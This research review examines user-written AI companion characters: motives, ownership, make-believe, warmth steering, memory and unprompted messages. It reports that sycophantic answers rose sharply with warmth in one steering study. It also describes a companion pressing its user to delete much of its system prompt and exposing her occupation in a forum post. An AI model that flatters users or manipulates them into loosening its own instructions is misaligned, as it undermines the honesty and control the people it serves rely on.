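Skjuve and colleagues surveyed a different group of 169 people. Most had customised ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, only 5% had used Character.AI, and 89% mainly wanted help with practical tasks. Their answers to open questions included seven motives, and most people gave several.

| Motive | Share | What participants asked for |
|---|---|---|
| More useful practical help | 83% | Clear, relevant answers without repeated instructions |
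| Emotional support or company | 40% | Warmth, patience and no judgement |
| Trust and reliability | 24% | Sources, consistency and a readiness to admit ignorance |
| Pushback | 19% | Honest criticism and firmness about unfinished tasks |
| The right degree of human likeness | 14% | A more natural manner, or a colder one |
| Creativity or play | 14% | Wit, banter and odd traits |
| An extension of oneself | 10% | The user's own values, interests and way of writing |

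Practical and social wishes often went together. Some people who used an AI mostly for work also wanted it to be friendly. But one participant made the AI less friendly in order to feel more in control, so designers shouldn't assume that everyone who customises wants a friend.

Better practical support was by far the most common outcome participants reported, at 79%. Only 8% described a place to work through difficult feelings, although 40% had wanted support or company. But the questions were open-ended, so more people may have had this experience without mentioning it. Some felt responsible for maintaining what they had made, while a sizeable group said they simply had a better tool.

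Skjuve and colleagues' idea of pseudo-autonomy, an illusion of control, is most convincing when applied to trust. One participant told the AI to double-check and triple-check its answers against credible sources. An instruction like this can make the answers sound more careful without making them more accurate, and the study didn't test accuracy. Another participant tried to stop the AI from flattering them and failed, but could see that it hadn't worked. Users are much more likely to overestimate their control over things they can't easily check than over tone, which they can judge for themselves.

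### Companions written for one person

In the loneliness study that used the ChatLab website, 22 participants made 118 private characters, between one and 13 each. Zheng and colleagues sorted these by purpose into five groups: emotional comfort, confronting a source of stress, intellectual conversation, self-discovery and therapeutic advice. One student talked only to an electronic dog. Others consulted characters written as the philosopher Martin Heidegger, an expert on relationships or a version of themselves.

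The least expected characters are the stressful ones. One participant practised talking to a simulated PhD supervisor, and another told a simulated ex-partner about regrets they had never expressed. A young woman whose family favoured boys had the chatbot play a mother who also favoured boys, and she played the beloved son to find out how that love felt. The chatbot spoiled the scene by making the mother fair to her daughters too, but the woman found some comfort in glimpsing a different kind of family.

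Other participants had the same difficulty. An adviser who was supposed to be irritable stayed calm, because the GPT models of the time were poor at portraying negative traits. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether any of these conversations helped. They also encouraged participants to experiment and reminded them every day, so the 118 characters participants made in about a week are probably more than they would have made on their own.

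Pang and colleagues compared ready-made and user-written partners by interviewing 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with AI. The participants were mostly young women, recruited through the Chinese platform rednote. Apps such as Xingye offer ready-made partners with a backstory and sometimes a professional actor's voice. These partners suit beginners because they require no skill at writing prompts. One man liked a partner whose unspoken thoughts appeared on the screen. On an imaginary trip to a restaurant, he could read that she wanted beef tripe, whereas his ex-girlfriend had always made him guess what she wanted.

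People who wrote their own partner could design one for a more specific need. A withdrawn woman made a lively boyfriend who encouraged her to go out and meet people. She also based a character on a man who had rejected her, and wrote into the prompt that he didn't like her. When she asked to be his girlfriend, the character said no, and it hurt as if the real man had rejected her again. Another woman enjoyed scolding her partner and hearing him apologise, so the user doesn't always take the weaker role. Need wasn't the only reason people started, since 21 of the 30 mentioned the same influencer, who had posted about dating ChatGPT.

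From these interviews Pang and colleagues propose an "AI Amplifier Effect", in which a companion intensifies the user's existing emotional state, with good, neutral or bad results. This would help explain why similar software comforts one person and makes another more dependent. But it is hard to test, because almost any outcome can be described as amplifying something that was already there. The lively boyfriend doesn't fit easily either, since he countered his author's shyness instead of intensifying it, so what users ask for may matter as much as their mood when they ask.

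### What a designer should expect

A platform that lets people write freely will get many fan characters and a lot of romance, often with a powerful or dangerous partner. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters meant for intimacy, and adding tags and warnings like those on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. Tags would help people choose, but they describe only how a story starts, so users also need a quick way to slow down or redirect a scene. Some already do this by telling the character to stop, then deleting that message so the story still reads well.

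Designers should also expect unpleasant characters, and shouldn't assume that the users who write them mean harm. A user may create a harsh supervisor to practise dealing with one, which won't work if the platform makes every character kind. A setting for how hostile a character may be, which can be changed during the chat, would serve that user better than one rule for everybody. Characters that claim to be therapists and scenes about self-harm need separate treatment, because the user's distress may be real.

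People also use the form for things it wasn't made for. Character.AI's form is designed for one character, but creators put whole families and classrooms into it. Some publish a "character" whose greeting is an announcement to their followers, because they have no better way to reach them. Platforms could meet both needs by offering a separate entry for each member of a cast and a simple page for news.

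Few users will get a character right the first time. About 70% of Skjuve and colleagues' participants changed their character's instructions after they thought they had finished. A platform that keeps earlier versions would let users experiment without losing the character they liked.

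## Whether making the character yourself deepens the bond

Many of the customisers in Skjuve and colleagues' study felt closer to their chatbots, but their reports can't show that customising caused the closeness. A company that adds a character editor to win users' loyalty is assuming that customising brings users closer to their chatbots, and so is a regulator who wants to restrict such editors.

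### Why surveys can't settle the question

People often edit a character because they already like it. After a month of daily chats, a user may have both a strong bond with the character and a long list of its habits to correct. People who are lonely, or who have written fan fiction for years, may also be more likely both to write a detailed character and to grow fond of it. Most people whose characters bored them have left the platform before anyone surveys its users.

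Statistical modelling doesn't remove these problems. *How psychological ownership contributes to the emergence of a parasocial preference* (Fröbel, 2025) uses structural equation modelling, which checks how well a proposed set of causes and effects fits people's answers. In the paper's model, feeling that a chatbot is one's own leads to a parasocial preference for it, which leads to loyalty and a willingness to pay more. But people may also come to feel that a chatbot is theirs because they prefer it, and a model with that cause and effect reversed could fit the same answers about as well.

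An experiment can do better by randomly choosing who gets to customise, so that both groups include similar numbers of lonely people and fan-fiction writers. The researcher still has to choose a chatbot for the other group. If the customisers mostly choose cheerful chatbots and everyone else gets a neutral default, the customisers may like theirs more because they chose it, or because cheerful chatbots are more likeable.

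A yoked control gives each control participant a chatbot that someone else chose. If Anna makes a cheerful male chatbot called Max, Ben gets the same Max without choosing anything. The two groups talk to the same set of characters, so the characters can't explain a difference between the groups.

Even in this design, Anna has two advantages over Ben. She made the choice, and Max suits her taste, whereas Ben may find cheerful men tiring. To separate these advantages, a researcher would need another group who were given characters matching their stated wishes but did none of the setting up.

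### What the experiments found

*Tailoring Your AI Friend*, summarised on the media researcher Jin Chen's personal website, is a yoked experiment in which 85 people chose the name, gender and personality of a text-based companion, and another 82 received chatbots matched to those choices. Customising had positive indirect effects on how people saw the chatbot, how much they enjoyed the conversation and whether they wanted to use it again. The summary doesn't mention any direct effects or give the sizes of the indirect ones.

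An indirect effect works through something in between, here mainly feelings such as a sense of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customising raises people's sense of control by one point, and that each extra point of control goes with 0.3 points more enjoyment. The indirect effect on enjoyment is then 0.3. But customising might also lower enjoyment by 0.3 in another way, such as by making the chatbot seem less alive, and then people who customised would enjoy the chatbot no more than people who didn't. Positive indirect effects therefore don't show that customisers liked their chatbots more overall. The link between control and enjoyment is also only a correlation, because the experiment randomised who customised a chatbot but not how much control they felt.

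An experiment of this size could also easily miss a small but real effect. With about 80 people in each group, it has a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more (the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread).

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, compared a visible choice by the user with hidden adaptation by the system. They had 162 US adults chat with a companion for ten minutes. Some saw no avatar, some picked one of seven animals from a gallery, and some described an avatar for an image model to draw, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses". Independently, half the participants got a chatbot with a steady style and half got one that adjusted its style to theirs. Brandt and Wang preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

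People who had described their own avatar reported more rapport than people who had picked one, at 3.96 against 3.53 on a five-point scale. The overall avatar effect accounted for an estimated 4% of the variation in rapport scores (ω² = .040). The gap between the two groups is about half a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen person who described an avatar would report more rapport than a randomly chosen person who picked one about 64% of the time.

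Rapport in the group with no avatar fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment can't establish whether describing an avatar increased rapport or choosing one from a gallery reduced it. Brandt and Wang favour the first explanation and credit users' creative agency. But the gallery's seven stock animals may have made the chatbot feel generic, and people in the gallery group spent more of their conversations on the AI system itself.

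Rapport was also the only one of seven outcomes on which the avatar made a significant difference. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if avatars had no effect, was .013. A simple correction for seven tests would require a value below .007. The result is worth following up, but it isn't firm evidence that making the character yourself deepens the bond, especially since no participant wrote a personality.

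The hidden adaptation had a clearer effect, and it was negative. Before each reply, the software analysed small words such as pronouns and articles in the user's last five messages, then instructed the model to adjust its style, for example by being more casual. People were less satisfied with this version (p = .009, ω² = .035) and found it less personal. They also rated the steady chatbot as more adaptive, although the adjusting one kept closer to their style as the conversation went on. Brandt and Wang suspect that the shifts made the character seem inconsistent, but they didn't test this directly.

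In *Me and my Replika*, Siemon, Strohmann and Islam (2026) studied the feeling of ownership rather than closeness. They used software to search 119,831 reviews of Replika for what users thought the app enabled them to do. In a pilot study, they linked these perceptions to known sources of ownership. They then varied the companion's design in two controlled experiments and found that the design features affected ownership only indirectly, through what people perceived. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much the features mattered. The finding suggests that an editing screen won't make a character feel like the user's own unless the user notices that the edits do something.

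In the fourth study, *Customizing Robot Personality* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 79 visitors to a Chicago museum planned a party with a robot called Nova. Nova was a small humanoid for some visitors and a wheeled machine with an arm for others. About half the visitors could set five of the robot's personality traits to low, middle or high, for example from "Quiet & Reserved" to "Talkative & Enthusiastic". For the rest, the traits stayed at the middle setting.

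| Average rating, out of 7 | Could customise | Could not | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike social qualities | 3.87 | 4.64 | .097 |
| Authenticity | 4.09 | 5.40 | .191 |
| Agency | 5.14 | 5.96 | .099 |
| Rapport | 5.80 | 5.31 | .059 |

Visitors who could customise Nova got on better with it but saw it as less authentic and less of an agent. They did not differ significantly from other visitors in attachment, closeness or enjoyment.

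The average combines different results for the two robots. Rapport rose only for the wheeled robot, from 4.72 to 6.05. Scores for humanlike qualities fell mainly for the humanoid, from 5.13 to 3.60.

This experiment had no yoked control, which would have given some visitors a personality that someone else had chosen. Visitors who couldn't customise Nova always got the bland middle personality, so the gain in rapport may come from the livelier personalities that others got rather than from the act of choosing. The loss of authenticity may also come from the timing of the customisation. Nova introduced itself to everybody with the middle settings, and people then used a slider to change a character they had already met, whereas people who write a chatbot character usually set its personality before the first conversation.

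All these experiments lasted only minutes. Brandt and Wang's participants chatted for ten minutes, and Zhang and colleagues' session took about 30. In a typical week, Ayrin spent longer than that with Leo every day. A short experiment can measure first impressions, such as rapport, but not whether someone seeks a character out when upset or grieves when it disappears. It also can't cover the months of small corrections people make to a character, which may matter more than how they first set it up.

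### Ownership, effort, control and similarity

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not it legally is. People can develop it by controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and putting something of themselves into it. Writing a character lets them do all three, so ownership is an obvious explanation for any effect of authorship. Brandt and Wang use it to explain their avatar result, but they asked only whether people felt able to choose the chatbot's appearance, not whether they felt the chatbot was theirs.

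A much larger experiment suggests that people can feel ownership of something they did little to create. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) studied small apps for changing a habit, such as walking more or cutting screen time. They assigned 300 people to five groups of 60. One group got a standard tracker. In the other four, a language model built each person an app from a goal and a few features they had picked. People in these four groups also answered three questions about what motivated them and mattered to them, but the model received the answers in only two of the groups. The researchers also varied whether people could request up to three revisions.

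| Ownership, out of 5 | No revisions | Revisions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Model did not see the answers | 2.88 | 2.80 |
| Model saw the answers | 3.49 | 3.16 |

People felt the most ownership of an app when the model had tailored it to them and they couldn't change it. Without revisions, tailoring raised ownership by 0.42 standard deviations. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory and didn't correct it for the number of tests, so it needs repeating. The experiment also tested apps rather than companions. But it comes close to including people who get something that suits them without having made it, the group that a yoked design lacks.

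Ahmed and colleagues think people feel ownership when they recognise themselves in the result. This could explain why tailoring worked for the apps and failed for Brandt and Wang's chatbot. Participants could see their own interests in the app, but found it almost impossible to notice the chatbot's adjustments to pronouns and articles. If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a companion that openly adopts a user's love of sailing might feel as much the user's own as one they wrote themselves.

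The IKEA effect, the tendency to value things more after working on them, gets little support. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, people who could revise a tailored app found the process more demanding than people who got an untailored app they couldn't revise, but didn't feel significantly more ownership. Among those who could revise, ownership fell from 3.49 after one revision to 3.08 after two and 2.57 after three. People probably asked for more changes when the first version was poor, so this drop doesn't show that revising reduces ownership.

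The IKEA effect may still apply when the work succeeds. In this experiment, each revision rebuilt the whole app and could remove something the person liked, so much of the effort was wasted. Character authors face a similar risk when a new line in a description changes more than they intended, which is a good reason to let them edit one part of a character without changing the rest.

Effort is also an unlikely explanation for the avatar result, because describing an owl takes a few seconds and the model supplies most of what makes a character seem alive. *Made in the Image of the Creator* (2026) compares creative work made with and without AI, and reports that AI help reduces creators' love for their work and their sense that it is authentic. The paper considers the IKEA effect as a rival explanation, since AI help usually means less effort. Whichever explanation is right, an author who has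 ChatGPT write Nora's whole card may care less about her than one who worked hard on every line. Nobody seems to have tested this with characters.

A sense of control is one of the routes in *Tailoring Your AI Friend*, and it fits the gain in rapport with Nova, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test it as the cause. But people who are offered control don't always feel it. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, allowing revisions had no detectable effect on how much choice or influence participants felt they had. Some found it hard to put what they wanted into words, and others didn't get what they asked for. One participant preferred the second version of an app to the final one.

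Similarity may also deepen the bond. People tend to like others who resemble them, which researchers call homophily, and given the choice they may make a chatbot that resembles them. *Tailoring Your AI Friend* includes homophily among its indirect routes, and the strength of that route depended on how people regarded machines. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because some characters are unlike the people who make them. One is an owl in reading glasses, and the withdrawn woman in Pang and colleagues' interviews made a lively boyfriend because he was different from her. In such cases, meeting a need may matter more than similarity.

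No direct test has confirmed any of these explanations for companions that people wrote and then used for months. Recognition fits the results of the short experiments best, and effort fits them worst. Designers who want a character to feel personal should therefore prioritise visible, meaningful choices rather than lengthen the form in the hope that extra effort will create a bond.

### How control might break the illusion

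Perceived social agency is how far a person sees a machine as a social being with its own will rather than as a tool. Customising can reduce it because the user chose the character's traits. If Sam wrote that Nora is patient, Sam can conclude from her patience on a bad day only that the instruction worked, whereas the same patience from a stranger would be evidence of the stranger's character. One visitor who customised the humanoid robot felt uncomfortable and found it "odd deciding how the robot would interact with me". A visitor with the wheeled robot enjoyed the same task and compared it to thinking of the traits a partner should have.

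*Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (2024) describes a similar effect in people who wrote programs for a robot. They tended to see the robot as a tool and felt responsible for making sure the objects it needed were in place. But only one of the seven people with no programming experience described the robot this way. The illusion may therefore weaken most when people think of themselves as programming. Writing a paragraph about a retired ship's engineer feels more like writing fiction, and some people who build their own agents do come to see them as autonomous.

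A loss of perceived agency could matter more over time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) proposes that perceived agency leads to parasocial interaction, then engagement, then attachment. If so, customising could weaken a bond at the first step even while it improves rapport. The evidence is correlational, though, and Zhang and colleagues found no difference in attachment after half an hour.

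The same study gives another reason to doubt that people need to write a character themselves to bond with it. People who already had AI companions also used a plain study chatbot for a month, and from the third week they responded to it more as they did to their own companions. The effects were weaker with the study chatbot, but people evidently brought expectations from their companions to a chatbot they hadn't written.

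It's hard to predict which robot a chatbot character would resemble. A character without a face or body might gain rapport from customising, as the wheeled robot did, and lose little. One with a realistic portrait and a natural voice might be more like the humanoid, but the humanoid's problem may have been its body rather than how it spoke.

Designers can make the controls more or less noticeable. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving some time between customising and interacting. They also cite earlier work in which broad settings reduced perceived agency less than detailed ones. A storytelling platform could follow this advice by keeping the editor out of the chat, so that users don't see a "grumpy" slider while talking to Nora. A platform worried about dependence could instead keep the controls in view to remind users that someone set them. The robot results make both ideas plausible, but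 no experiment has shown that visible controls prevent dependence.

### Feeling something for an invented character

Some users respond strongly to their own characters even though they know exactly what they wrote. Ayrin grieved for Leo, and the woman who had written a character to dislike her was still hurt when he turned her down.

Philosophers have long discussed the same puzzle in connection with novels and films. In 1975 Colin Radford asked how people can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel. Three statements seem true but can't all be:

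- People feel real emotions, such as pity, for fictional characters.
- To feel such an emotion for someone, a person has to believe that they exist.
- People know that fictional characters don't exist.

Radford accepted that the emotion is real but concluded that it is irrational. Other philosophers deny that it is irrational. They think a vivid thought is enough to cause emotion, just as someone sitting in an armchair can shudder when they imagine falling from a cliff.

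Kendall Walton questioned the first statement. In his example, a man called Charles watches a film in which green slime comes towards the camera. Charles's heart pounds and he grips his seat, but he doesn't run away or warn anybody. Walton argued that Charles is playing a game of make-believe with the film as its prop, much as children pretend tree stumps are bears. It is true in the game that Charles fears the slime, but he isn't literally afraid of it.

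In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have a meaning within make-believe. People can still learn about the world from them, roughly as they learn from a scientific instrument. The account is "prop-oriented", meaning that the pretence serves an interest in the prop itself. For example, someone who says that a town lies on the heel of Italy pretends that the country is a boot in order to talk about a real place. The account suits a person who asks ChatGPT for a fact better than it suits Ayrin, who was interested in Leo and his story.

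Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, develops a version that fits companions more closely in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2026). Its abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. Roberts challenges the view that fluent language is evidence of a mind. Perceiving, feeling and sensing one's own internal state seem closely tied to having a living body, and it's unclear how a digital system could do any of them. Even if chatbots have no minds, people can still talk to them as if they did, because they often imagine or pretend they are talking to an independent agent with its own experiences, as they do with characters in traditional fiction.

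Roberts describes these fictions as interactive, jointly made and self-involving, and says they can mix the real world with an imaginary one. This explains a good deal about Ayrin. Leo quizzed her about real exams, and she had a part in the story herself, whereas Tolstoy's readers can pity Anna Karenina but can't talk with her.

It also helps explain how an author can be moved by their own invention. Sam may have written every word of Nora's card, but the model writes her replies. He knows what kind of person she is without knowing what she will say when he tells her that his father has died, so her answer can move him as it could a reader.

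The make-believe account could also explain the mixed robot results. A theatre audience knows that the actors are following a script and can still enjoy the play. Similarly, people who set a robot's personality might see it as less genuine and still get on with it better, because they have joined in the make-believe. Zhang and colleagues didn't set out to test this explanation, so confirming it would take a new experiment.

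### Objections to the make-believe account

Roberts's account may understate what people feel is at stake. According to the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, the account explains why people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off. Neuroscience News describes users as suffering "zero moral guilt". But Roberts's paper is a philosophical argument, and its abstract contains no measurements of guilt. Some of Skjuve and colleagues' participants felt responsible for maintaining the AI they had customised, which suggests that at least a few people do have qualms.

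Ayrin's grief is not a decisive counterexample, because she may have mourned Leo without thinking that he suffered, just as a reader can mourn a character without thinking that the novelist did anything wrong. Her behaviour does count against Walton's claim about fear, if we extend it to love and grief. Charles stays in his seat, whereas Ayrin reorganised her weeks around Leo and paid $200 a month for more time with him. It seems more natural to say that her feelings were real and didn't require her to believe in Leo.

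Not everyone is pretending. Make-believe requires people to know, at some level, that the character is invented. The "bounded personhood" that Manoli and colleagues describe fits this condition, but the make-believe account doesn't cover someone who has become convinced that a character is conscious and needs rescuing. A conversation log may not show the difference, because a person absorbed in a game and a person with a false belief can type the same words.

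Other philosophers doubt that a character's mind is only pretend. Followers of Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and wishes if people need to attribute them to predict what it will do. The easiest way to predict Nora's next reply is to treat her as an impatient woman who likes to be useful. On this view, a character that is stable enough might have a simple kind of mind. Roberts would presumably answer that Nora could be predictable in this way without having feelings, which matter most to someone wondering whether she can be hurt.

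The most practical objection is that a make-believe experience can still do harm. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the comparison with interactive fiction is insightful, but argues that it doesn't resolve worries about dependence, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. A person can know that a casino's lights and music are there for effect and still gamble away their rent money. Similarly, a user can know that Leo is a character and still spend 56 hours in the app in one week.

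Roberts also warns that friendly fictional characters may persuade people of things that are false or unethical, because they talk about the real world as well as the imaginary one. Knowing what the card says does little to protect the user who wrote it. Ayrin knew she had made Leo possessive, but she couldn't judge from that whether he was right about anatomy.

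## Settings for warmth, memory and unprompted messages

Three settings affect a user's relationship with a character: how warmly the character behaves, what the software stores about the user, and whether the character can write first. Changing the character's name or portrait has much less effect. Users can ask for some of this behaviour in the character's definition, as Ayrin did when she made Leo possessive. But the platform chooses the defaults, and users who never open the settings keep them.

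### Warmth

Warmth is hard to study with prompts, because a participant who finds a chatbot too formal can ask it to relax. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, avoided this problem by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They used nearly 16,000 pairs of replies to train a steering vector, which is a list of numbers. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, for example with jokes, expressions of emotion or claims that the chatbot had experiences of its own, and the other was distant. Adding the vector to the activations at one layer of the model makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely.

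The vector is a direction, and a multiplier, λ (lambda), sets how far to move along it:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is most sociable at +1, and is cold and formal at −1. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, its score for relationship-seeking moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only a prompt.

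The main experiment enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a steered version of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model had a memory of earlier chats. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey roughly a month later.

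People rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but ratings peaked at about λ = 0.5 and fell at the full dose. Attachment followed a similar curve. With only five doses, the exact peak is uncertain, and the λ scale is specific to this vector, so a platform couldn't simply copy the setting. Still, a company evidently doesn't need an extreme setting to produce the strongest attachment. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model scored about λ = 0.28, and the trend was upward.

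Over the month, warmth lost some of its appeal, but people grew more attached. In the first session, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more than they had at first. People also felt increasingly sad at the end of each week's conversations, especially if they had a warm version. Most of that increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the model.

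Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. By their count, 23% of participants came to like the AI less but miss it more. They estimate that one more person fell into this group for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rose to one more for every 11 when the warm version discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed policy. The researchers sorted people by the direction of their trends, however slight, so being in this group is not a diagnosis.

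The researchers also wanted a measure of attachment that didn't rely on self-reports. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Participants received the same pay either way, so saying goodbye took up their own time, but 44% chose to do it.

Some of the goodbyes were probably politeness, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. People weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, so the longer contact may not be the cause. The test is weaker evidence about warmth, because the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but the coldest version also got many.

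Participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, from 0 ("I will never do this") to 100 ("I will certainly do this"). After a month, people who used a warm version scored an average of 5.83 points higher than those who used a cold one, adjusting for their answers at the start. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised the score by 7.5 points. Neither warmth nor personal conversation had a significant effect on people who had only one session.

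Nobody in these experiments wrote a character or chose its warmth, so people who pick a loving partner may respond differently. But the results still help platforms choose a default. Warmth can't be off by default as notifications can, because every reply has some tone. A platform could set the default somewhat below the peak. Users would lose little practical value, since participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, but the first conversation would be less appealing and some newcomers might leave.

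A warmth setting lets users choose what suits them, and some of the people Skjuve and colleagues studied deliberately made their AI colder. But users usually choose at the start, when warmth appeals to them most. The platform could ask them again after a month.

A cap on warmth makes more sense for a companion that a company presents as a source of everyday support than for a storytelling platform, where effusive lovers are a large part of what people write and read.

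Whoever sets a character's warmth should be able to see what else changes with it. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, so a user who moves a slider towards "affectionate" may also get a character that agrees with them more. A separate control for honesty would be useful, but the platform would have to test that it worked independently of the warmth setting.

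### What the software remembers

The summaries and pinned facts that help a character remember also amount to a file about the user.

Memory had surprisingly little effect in the steering experiment, although participants noticed it easily. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose model had a memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the rest. Participants with the memory models saw the AI as slightly more of a friend, but they didn't like it more. Warm versions seemed to remember more than cold ones, even when they had no memory.

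But a month of short chats may be too little to show how much memory matters to someone like Ayrin, who cried whenever Leo lost his memory. Memory may also matter more at particular moments than on average. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. One said her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel that he had genuinely remembered.

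Two characters can seem equally attentive in conversation but store very different information about the user. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code, prompts and documentation of 12 open-source projects without running them. The projects were four companions, four assistants, three add-on components and one meant as both companion and assistant. Companions and assistants used much the same memory systems but often stored different things. The assistant GAIA's model is prompted to treat only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, and to exclude its own guesses. Miru, a companion app, also stores the model's impressions of the user.

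Suppose Sam tells Nora that he slept badly. One system would store exactly that, while another might add a guess that Sam is anxious and avoids talking about it. A wrong guess can affect Nora's replies for months, and Sam can't tell from a reply whether it is based on what he said or on what the system guessed.

Systems also handle forgetting differently. When a user deletes a memory in the assistant Leon, the program marks the record as deleted but erases it only after a retention period. A component called Ombre Brain imitates human forgetting by giving each memory a score that falls over time, but more slowly if the memory is important or emotionally intense. This may feel natural, but the memory of a bad evening could outlast a detail the user wanted to keep.

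Keeping long-term memory off by default protects people who don't expect a casual chat to leave a record, but a companion that forgets everything overnight is useless to many of the people who want one. Asking users before the first conversation whether they want the chatbot to remember what they say would serve both groups better than a switch in the settings.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends flexible memory that users control, with clear ways to delete memories or start afresh. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) addresses whether, when and how a companion should mention what it has stored, because people welcome some reminders and not others. Sam may want Nora to know that his father has died but not to raise it while they talk about brakes. Platforms could let users mark a memory as "don't bring up unless I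 do", but most people won't sort their memories one by one, so platforms still need a cautious default.

A memory limit could apply only to the character's guesses about the user. For example, guesses could expire after a month unless the user confirms them. This would delete some correct guesses along with the wrong ones, but the user's own statements would stay.

There is a strong case for letting users inspect the file, since they need to see a record to correct it, but some won't enjoy seeing it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion called Day, then were shown its profiles of them and its goal for each conversation. Some felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. Yun and colleagues recommend transparency on demand, which here would mean a page that users can open if they want to.

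### How a character comes to write first

A language model does nothing between messages. Nora can write to Sam unprompted only if an ordinary program calls the model, usually when a timer, which developers call a heartbeat, goes off. The program puts together a prompt that may include the time, recent conversation and how long Sam has been away. The model writes something, and the program sends it, saves it or discards it.

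Feng and colleagues found that companions and assistants often use the time when the user is away differently. In the companion pulse, the model chooses at each heartbeat whether to explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if the model rests, the program saves a short note for later prompts. The character may therefore mention an afternoon when the user never opened the app as though it had lived through it. The assistant Sentient uses such time to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions.

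Some companions also use a user's absence to estimate their mood. Miru's prompt describes silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, and the program adjusts its estimate as the gap grows. Someone who has just had a busy week could come back to a character that treats them as distant.

The companions also needed less reason to send a message. Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, given the user's priorities and the timing, while Miru can send a light greeting just because the user has been quiet. Users can easily dismiss a useless reminder, but they can't judge a "thinking of you" message by its usefulness, and dismissing it may feel like hurting someone.

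### Why people who set the timer still feel that the character chose

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of them as romantic partners. One had mentioned in passing her regret about a school she never attended. Later, a timer she had set up woke the model, and it searched the school's website. She was deeply moved, even though she knew about the timer, because she felt that while "waking him up was programmed", he had decided for himself what to do next.

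This is partly right as a description of the software. She had set when the model would run and which tools it could use, but nobody had told it to look up the school. It did so because of a remark in its stored history and the probabilities it calculates for any text, and neither requires the model to want anything. But she couldn't have predicted the result, and it fitted something personal she had told him. If a person had done the same, those would be good reasons to think they had chosen to.

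This feeling can affect how people configure the software. One woman deleted much of her system prompt after her companion described it as too controlling and made what she called a "strong suggestion" to change it. The woman with the school memory worked hard to connect an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Another set up a file for her companion's wishes, but stepped in when he revealed her occupation in a forum post.

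Feng and colleagues conclude that users needn't read everything a companion writes for itself, but should be able to inspect and correct both records about themselves and actions that reach beyond the relationship, such as purchases or messages to other people. This distinction is sensible because it allows the fiction of a private diary without hiding anything that could harm the user or a stranger.

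The ten women had all posted publicly about their companions, and six had no programming experience before they started. Their experiences show that understanding the mechanism doesn't reliably remove the feeling, though not how common the feeling is. This matters because *How AI Companionship Develops* proposes that perceived agency comes before attachment.

### Refusals in code and refusals in a prompt

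A companion that can write first needs some way to handle "no". Feng and colleagues found several.

| System | What happens after a refusal | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next invitation to play a game comes later | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions become rarer | Code, once a model has judged that the user refused |
| GAIA (assistant) | The prompt asks the model not to repeat the offer | The model following its prompt |
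| Miru (companion) | The user's response goes into a record of the relationship | How the model later interprets the record |

Code can check a condition before a message goes out and block every message that fails it, whereas an instruction in a prompt only makes the model likely to hold back. Whether the default is to send or stay silent also matters. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends the user's phone whatever the model writes unless the model produces a particular marker for doing nothing, so muddled replies get sent too.

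Here is an invented schedule for Nora that enforces Sam's refusal in code. Its quiet hours, waiting times and activity checks come from the systems above.

1. A timer goes off every hour, on the hour.
2. The program stops if Sam hasn't switched on messages from Nora. They are off to begin with.
3. It stops if a pause is in force.
4. It stops between 21:00 and 09:00.
5. It stops if Sam has written in the past 24 hours, or if Nora has written first in the past three days.
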